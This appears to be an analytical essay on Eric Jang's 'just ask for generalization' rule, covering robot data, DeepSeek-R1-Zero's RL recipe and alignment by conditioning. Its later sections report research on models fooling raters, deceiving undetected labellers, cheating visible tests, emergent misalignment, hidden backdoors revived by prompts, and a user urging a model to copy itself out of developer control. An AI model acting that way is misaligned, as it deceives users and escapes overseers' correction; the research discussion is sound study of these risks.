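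Jang's change of mind about home robots is a good test of how much guidance the rule gives. He had planned to collect the data in customers' homes, following Tesla's strategy for driving and the textbook view that doing well in a domain requires a lot of data from it. In September 2026, he gave rough numbers for the mixture that companies use instead: millions of hours of first-person video, hundreds of thousands of hours from hand-held grippers, tens of thousands of hours of remote-controlled robots, and only a few hours of high-quality demonstrations on the particular robot.

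Both plans are "scale first", so the slogan alone couldn't have helped Jang choose between them, and for a while he chose the wrong one. The fuller recipe was a better guide because it recommends training on related but different tasks. Jang also reports that general models such as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which nobody specialised for controlling robots, now do some robotic tasks quite competently. This is about as close to just asking as robotics has come. Still, he expects the first general-purpose home robots only in October 2027, and he expects them to be more interesting than useful.

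### The reasoning bet

Language models were a harder test of the rule. In 2021 Jang called prompt engineering, or wording requests well, a viable way to improve models. In *As Rocks May Think* (February 2026), he calls it a dead end. He compares it to prospecting for "lucky circuits", pieces of reasoning ability that happened to form in pretraining. "Let's think step by step", or perhaps a threat or a bribe, could activate these circuits. But in GPT-4 and earlier models they were too weak for the wording to matter much, and the model had to learn better ones.

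What worked was on-policy RL. Jang's example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The recipe is short:

1. Start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that has been through pretraining only. Give it no worked examples of good reasoning.
2. Give it a problem with a checkable answer, in a template that asks it to reason first and answer afterwards. Sample a group of attempts.
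3. Let a program score each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code against tests. A smaller rule rewards the right format. Nobody grades the reasoning.
4. Make the attempts that beat their group's average more likely and the others less likely, then repeat with the updated model.

The algorithm in the last step is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). If the $G$ attempts at a problem earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, attempt $i$ gets the weight

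$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. Each right attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, applied to every word of the attempt.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over many attempts. The later version of DeepSeek's paper, in the journal *Nature*, gives 77.9%, according to Nature Asia. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to stop and reconsider its steps, though nobody had trained it on examples of doing so.

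RL produced an ability that no prompt had drawn out of the earlier models, which counts against Jang's 2021 advice. It used a reward based only on whether the answer was right. Jang admits he would have found this unintuitive. He compares it to training a model only on where the planets end up and finding that it has learned the laws of physics in between.

But the recipe depends heavily on pretraining. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every attempt gets zero weight and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. A model that solves each problem 15.6% of the time gets at least one of eight attempts right on 74% of problems, compared with 0.8% for a model that succeeds one time in a thousand. Jang puts a strong base model first among the recipe's requirements, ahead of on-policy training, rule-based rewards and enough computation to sample many long answers.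 His 2021 estimate of the resources needed also accounts for this, because it grew with the variety of the model's actions, and pretraining reduces that variety by making most continuations very unlikely.

Jang concludes that an algorithm that fails from a weak starting point may work from a strong one. This sensible lesson weakens his case from 2021, because his colleagues' struggles with RL on robots began from starting points that are weak by today's standards. It also suggests a different reason why simple ideas go untried. R1-Zero is a very simple idea, and Jang says it came late mainly because the models and computation weren't ready, though he thinks it also took some courage.

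Supervised learning then came back after RL. R1-Zero mixed languages, was hard to read and got worse at ordinary writing. To make DeepSeek-R1, the team alternated supervised learning and RL, and one supervised stage used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Small models trained only to imitate R1's written reasoning also did better than small models trained with the same RL. This fits the 2021 essay rather well, because RL produced the expert that supervised learning usually lacks, and imitation passed on what that expert had learned to other models.

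He now wonders whether the balance will shift back. The internet used to contain few written-out chains of reasoning, but models now produce them in bulk. Future base models might reason well enough for simpler methods like STaR to suffice, where a model writes solutions and trains on the ones that reach the right answer. He also describes a new way to handle exploration, a classic problem in RL, by telling a language model to think about everything it has tried so far and try something else.

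The learning signal is still the weak point of RL. In May 2026 Jang explained on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast how he had rebuilt AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Patel's introduction to the episode, *Eric Jang*, summarizes the contrast they drew with plain policy-gradient RL, which has to work out which of perhaps 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) led to the right answer. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. AlphaGo's search looks ahead from each position, averages the wins and losses that follow each move, and returns a better move than the network would have chosen. The network then learns to predict that move, so it has a training label for every turn.

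That is supervised learning with search as the teacher, and it makes the 2021 choice between search and learning look less sharp. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. Attempts to give language models a similar tree of reasoning steps never caught on, and Jang thinks this was most likely because the models' own reasoning was the bottleneck.

### Whose knowledge is it?

Jang and Sutton both advise against building in human knowledge, but language models learn almost entirely from human knowledge. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates two readings of Sutton. On the "hard" reading, scale is all you need, which she thinks few language researchers seriously believe. On the "soft" reading, methods that rely on human knowledge have tended to lose to methods that rely on computation. She doubts that language models fit even the soft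 reading, because their knowledge comes from the training data, which people have to write, whereas a Go program can generate as many games as it needs.

Companies are also increasingly commissioning this knowledge. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that companies spend on experts who write questions and model answers for the same abilities that benchmarks measure. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, with examples in place of hand-written rules.

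Jang can accept nearly all of this, because his rule is to prefer data to clever design, and that data can contain human knowledge. The objection applies more to the word "scale", which suggests that progress comes from buying computers when a lot of it comes from commissioning and choosing text. In slides on the same argument, Rogers adds that synthetic data can teach a model the form of a summary but can't supply the facts in it. That seems right for facts about the world, but it's less convincing for mathematics, where a checker can confirm answers that no human wrote down. Jang mentions that people already get new proofs of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by asking for them.

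Sutton also has doubts. In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he says that language models learn what people would say, not what will happen, and have no real goal against which to check whether an answer was right. He grants that they use massive computation, but he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson. Patel asks why a language model can't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answers that starting from human knowledge is harmless in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into that approach. He points to AlphaZero, which improved on AlphaGo by learning without human games.

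R1-Zero is a reasonable reply to this, since it started from human text and then improved by trial and error. Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that relearning everything from scratch would also take an enormous amount of computation. This is less obvious in Go, because a player that moves at random wins about half its games against a copy of itself and so has something to learn from on the first day. A program that writes random text will never solve a competition problem, so it would never get a useful signal under GRPO. Sutton could still be right about the long run, though he told Patel that the bitter lesson describes one period of history and needn't hold for the next 70 years.

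Sutton's sharper criticism is that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well. He argues that when a network does, it's because researchers tried designs until they found one that did, and that nobody knows what was in the training data of language models. BC-Z is a useful case because its training tasks are listed. The robot carried out instructions it had never trained on, so the generalisation was real, if modest. But people had chosen the sentence encodings and rewritten the action targets, which is roughly the trial and error Sutton describes. Jang's advice to ask for generalisation works better once somebody has done that design work.

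The case for built-in assumptions is strongest where feedback is slow. An experiment in biology may take a week, which gives a researcher about 50 results a year, far too few for a method that needs a million. Good methods save computation even where feedback is fast. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, cut the computation needed to train a very strong player by a factor of 40. Sutton also leaves some room for built-in assumptions in his essay, where he notes that modern vision networks keep a few, such as convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector across an image.

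### Putting the rule to work

Jang's rule is easy to make unfalsifiable, because its defenders can blame any failure on too little data or, since 2026, on too weak a starting model. The rule is useful only if some results would count against it. One such result would be if a team made its training data ten times more varied and success kept rising on the training tasks but stayed flat on held-out tasks. Another would be if a rival method with explicit search or value estimates won on the same data and computation, by a margin that grew with scale. The Atari result with poor data is a partial example of the second, though it doesn't show how the margin changes with scale.

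A researcher deciding whether to follow the rule on a particular project could ask four things:

1. Does an existing model ever succeed? Try it a few hundred times with a sensible request. If it usually works, ask and move on. If it sometimes works and a program can check the result, trial and error has something to build on. If it fails 300 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 1%, and better pretraining or some demonstrations should come first.
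2. What does one verdict cost, in time and money? Jang's team needed people standing beside robots, and DeepSeek needed a program that compares two answers. The dearer the verdict, the more it pays to build in what you already know.
3. Is there plenty of varied data from somewhere else? Before collecting thousands of hours from the exact setting, train on the nearest cheap substitute, add a little of the real thing and measure success on held-out tasks. This small experiment might have spared Jang his belief about customers' homes.
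4. What result would make you stop? Write it down before the first large run, along with the simplest rival method and the budget it gets. After the run there will always be a reason to try one more order of magnitude.

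## Can a model be made to behave well by asking?

Jang's essay applies its rule to alignment, the problem of getting a model to do what people really want, only once. Igor Mordatch, who reviewed a draft, had remarked that next-word prediction works surprisingly well as a stand-in for what people want from a language model. But alignment was still unsolved, and ironically many attempts at it relied on RL. Jang's answer in *Just Ask for Generalization* was his usual recipe:

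1. Run the model and collect its outputs.
2. Label each output in hindsight with the alignment objective it happened to meet, such as "honest" or "flatters the user".
3. Train the model by supervised learning to predict $p(y \mid x, g)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $g$ the label.
4. When using the model, set $g$ to the objective you want.

Asking is attractive because good behaviour is hard to express as a training loss on single examples, but people can often describe it when they see it. Jang didn't test the idea, and he admitted that "just asking the AI to be nice" sounds flippant. But he thought such "borderline-naive" ideas deserved to be taken more seriously, because large models seemed to generalise better as they grew.

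### Labels in the training text

The closest test is Korbak, Shi and colleagues' *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They don't seem to have been responding to Jang, and they compare their method to the Decision Transformer. They split the training text into sentences or lines of code and had an automatic scorer rate each one. They put a "good" token before those that scored above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. They trained a network with 124 million parameters to predict this tagged text, which totaled 3.32 billion tokens. To generate text with the network, they started with the "good" token.

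The three tasks were avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. On the first, the average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Throwing out the bad documents also worked, but on the other two tasks it reduced general ability more than any other method did. This supports Jang's advice to keep bad examples and label them.

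The timing of the labels also mattered. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 with labels from the start, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. The team then had another language model search for prompts that would draw out personal information. The model with early labels took ten rounds to reach the score that a model with late labels reached after one. But scores rose round after round with every method. Because the scorer that produced the labels was also used to grade the results, the experiment couldn't detect anything the scorer missed.

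These models were tiny, and more recent work uses somewhat larger ones. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and scattered a warning tag through harmful passages in the training data. They also added rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals, and moral lessons. As the model wrote, they steered it away from the tag by discarding the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to it.

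The test was whether the good behaviour would last through further training on harmless school mathematics, which often weakens safety training. After it, harmful requests succeeded about 8% of the time, compared with about 30% for a model that saw the tags only in fine-tuning. That second model had ordinary pretraining, so the tags probably don't explain the whole difference. The extra data alone had cut the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. Pretraining on only the safest text raised it to 43.8%, perhaps because the model never learned what to avoid.

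Later work has varied the tags. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) places safety tags and written reflections at regular intervals in the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address in front of it. This sped up training by as much as 33%, and prompting with a suitable address reduced harmful output. But in experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with tags were worse at working out the hidden character of a text from a short prompt, perhaps because the tags had given them less practice at it.

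A "good" token also has a structural weakness, because it sits in the same stream as the text, and later text can outweigh it. Let $k$ be the kind of text that is being written, $c$ the text so far and $w$ the next token. An ordinary language model in effect computes

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, P(w \mid k, c)$$

The model has to infer $k$ from the context, so whoever writes the context controls what it infers. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) build directly on Korbak's method but give the model $k$ through a separate channel that the text can't change. They also replace the two labels with 844 features they extracted from the internal activity of another language model.

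The researchers asked their 3-billion-parameter model to bring a given concept into its replies. Another AI then added text to the prompt to try to suppress the concept. The model kept 92% of its score for the concept, while two stronger open models given the request in an ordinary prompt kept 26% and 19%. The method is expensive because labelling a full-sized dataset would add about half the cost of pretraining. An attacker who can write directly into the model's internals can still remove most of the effect. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can make a request hard to override, but not that a model asked to be honest would be honest.

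### Why asking might be safer than optimising

Alignment researchers made a safety case for asking in 2022. RL optimizes for the highest score, which may lead to strange behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring. A conditioned model reproduces the part of its data that fits the request, so its behaviour should stay close to what people have done. If the people who provided the data never broke a vase on the way to the goal, the model probably won't either, even if breaking one doesn't affect the score. Conditioning also keeps more of the variety in the data, which helps if you want several drafts to choose from.

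You can also decide how much to ask for, and there are three main ways to do it:

1. Ask for a fixed score that you would be happy with.
2. Ask for a percentile of past scores, such as the top tenth.
3. Favour higher scores exponentially, as the multi-game Atari model did. In the simplest version, you draw the score $R$ to ask for with probability proportional to $P(R)\,e^{R}$, where $P(R)$ is how common that score is in the data.

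The choice of method can greatly change how often the model produces an answer that fools the raters. Suppose that, of 1,000 recorded answers, one fools the raters and scores 10, 99 are good and score 5, and 900 score 0. Asking for a 5 never produces the trick answer. Asking for the top tenth produces it 1% of the time. The exponential method produces it about 59% of the time, because it gives the trick answer a weight of $e^{10}$, which is about 148 times the $e^{5}$ it gives each good answer.

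The third method is also a form of RL. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability of trajectory $\tau$ under a model that imitates the data without any request. Drawing the score first and then asking for it gives

$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{R(\tau)}\big]$$

Now take any other policy $\pi$, and measure how far it has drifted from $\pi_0$ by the KL divergence, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = E_\pi[\log \pi(\tau) - \log \pi_0(\tau)]$. This is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

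$$E_\pi[R] - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log Z - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The left side is what RL maximises when it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The right side is largest when its last term is zero, which means $\pi = \pi^*$. So this kind of asking and this kind of RL have the same ideal result. This assumes that the model produces the whole trajectory, as it does when it writes text. If chance also affects the outcome, asking has the usual problem of favouring actions that succeeded only by luck. "Ask, don't optimise" is therefore a less useful safety rule than it sounds. It matters more how extreme the request is and how far the result can move from the data.

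The people who made this case also described its limits. A model that imitates people will do about as well as the best of them and not much better, whereas RL can go further, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did. Jang proposed getting past this limit by letting the model act, labelling what it does and training on that too. But the training data then changes with the model's behaviour. Asking for the top tenth can make a behaviour up to ten times as common in one round, so in the worst case a one-in-a-million trick could become the dominant behaviour after six rounds. The hope is that bad behaviour would appear gradually enough for people to notice it and mark it down. A model asked for high scores also still exploits the raters to some extent, and does so more as the requested score rises.

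### The answers the labeller misses

Even a modest request depends on accurate labels. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are deceptive. A labeller catches 80 of those and marks the other 920 answers "honest", including 20 that are deceptive. A model that fits this data perfectly will deceive you 2.2% of the time (20 in 920) when you ask for an "honest" answer.

That is much better than 10%, but the labeller can't detect any of the remaining deception, so it will find none if it checks the new model. Another round of Jang's recipe won't help, since the labeller will mark the new deceptive answers "honest" as well. If the model's lies were subtler and the labeller caught only 50 of the 100, the rate would be 50 in 950, or 5.3%, and the labeller would still find none. RL with the same labeller would miss the same kind of deception, and would train the model to produce more of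 it whenever deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones.

Jang could reply that a large network might learn what honesty is and treat the 20 mistakes as noise. This is possible, especially if the mistakes are random. But a labeller tends to miss subtle lies, so the mistakes have a pattern that a network good at absorbing data can also learn. The training teaches the model what this labeller would call honest. Whether the model generalises to real honesty is an empirical question, and recent experiments on narrow training data give some idea of what can happen.

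### Learning more than the examples show

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. The training examples, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), were requests for help with Python that the assistant answered with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 generalised in a way nobody had asked for. They also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

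One of the controls supports Jang's argument. It used the same insecure code, but the user's request gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version showed almost no broad misalignment in the standard tests. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from the request.

Two teams turned this effect into a method called inoculation prompting. They train the model on examples of bad behaviour with an added instruction to behave that way, then leave the instruction out when using the model. This is roughly Jang's recipe in reverse, because it describes the bad behaviour as if it had been requested and then doesn't request it. Neither team seems to have started from Jang, though both discuss Korbak's work as related.

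In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered other questions in English, but still often in capitals. When half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, a model trained without the instruction spoke Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half made the model reliably speak French.

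The same trick worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost removed the broad misbehaviour on three datasets, including the insecure code, though the models still learned the narrow habit. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising, so training changes the model's general character less. In support of this, a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention any flaw in the code had no such effect.

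In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could still learn something useful from bad data. They trained a small model entirely on programs that cheat by writing in the answer to the one visible test. When the training instructions asked for this cheating, the model cheated less afterwards and solved more problems properly. Two of the four instructions left it better at programming than it was before this training. The researchers got similar results for flattery, rude replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

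Inoculation has a practical advantage over Jang's proposal, because nobody has to label individual answers. But the developer must know in advance what is wrong with the data, so the 20 unnoticed lies would still be a problem. Its effect can also depend on the exact wording. One instruction used against flattery was to "behave as if the above solution is correct", and Wichers and colleagues found that replacing "behave" with "respond" made it much less effective. How strongly an instruction brings out the bad behaviour before training is a useful guide to how well it will work as an inoculation. The two were correlated in four of five cases, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the instructions had no effect on the untrained model.

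The more serious weakness is that the bad behaviour may remain and reappear under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues retested the models trained on insecure code that was presented as having a legitimate purpose. When they worded the questions like class material, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%. They also inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. Harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could then trigger misalignment, which they did not do in the original model.

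In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in the same unusual format as those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" cut this to 1% or less in most training runs, but putting the instruction back raised it to nearly 100%. Even telling the model never to adopt an unexpected character sometimes brought the behaviour back, which is a problem for controlling a model by asking. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Prompts revive the behaviour most strongly when they put the model into an internal state like the one the training instruction produces, and this similarity predicts their effect better than their wording does.

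Mixing in good data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for boredom on a road trip. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean, contrasting examples can turn weakly harmful training data into a hidden backdoor. Under the inoculation instruction, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% with cheating examples alone to 15.7% with clean examples mixed in.

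This makes Jang's recipe look riskier, because it depends on contrast. Training on "honest" and "deceptive" answers side by side teaches the model to tell them apart, but also to deceive when cued. That tradeoff may be acceptable if the developer controls the label. It is less acceptable if a stray phrase from a user can act as the label, which is why a separate channel like Castillo's is attractive.

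One detail of Jang's proposal, labeling the model's own outputs, has some support. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 while training it to give wrong answers to trivia questions. Repeating the training instruction later produced misaligned replies 11.6% of the time if the wrong answers were GPT-4.1's own, and 21.6% if they came from Qwen3-32B. Harmless variants of the instruction produced no misaligned replies. A similar change helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a dependable fix.

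All of these tests use situations that researchers can easily set up, but the requests that matter most may concern situations that no training data covers. *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that training a model as a chatbot and hoping it will behave well with far more power relies on very distant generalisation. It suggests adding hard decisions to the training data, such as what to do when a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. This fits Jang's advice to train on many related tasks, and developers could start testing it now with fairly simple fine-tuning experiments. The essay also warns that if the rest of the training rewards seeking power, a model that reasons well may conclude that the label "helpful assistant" does not describe it.
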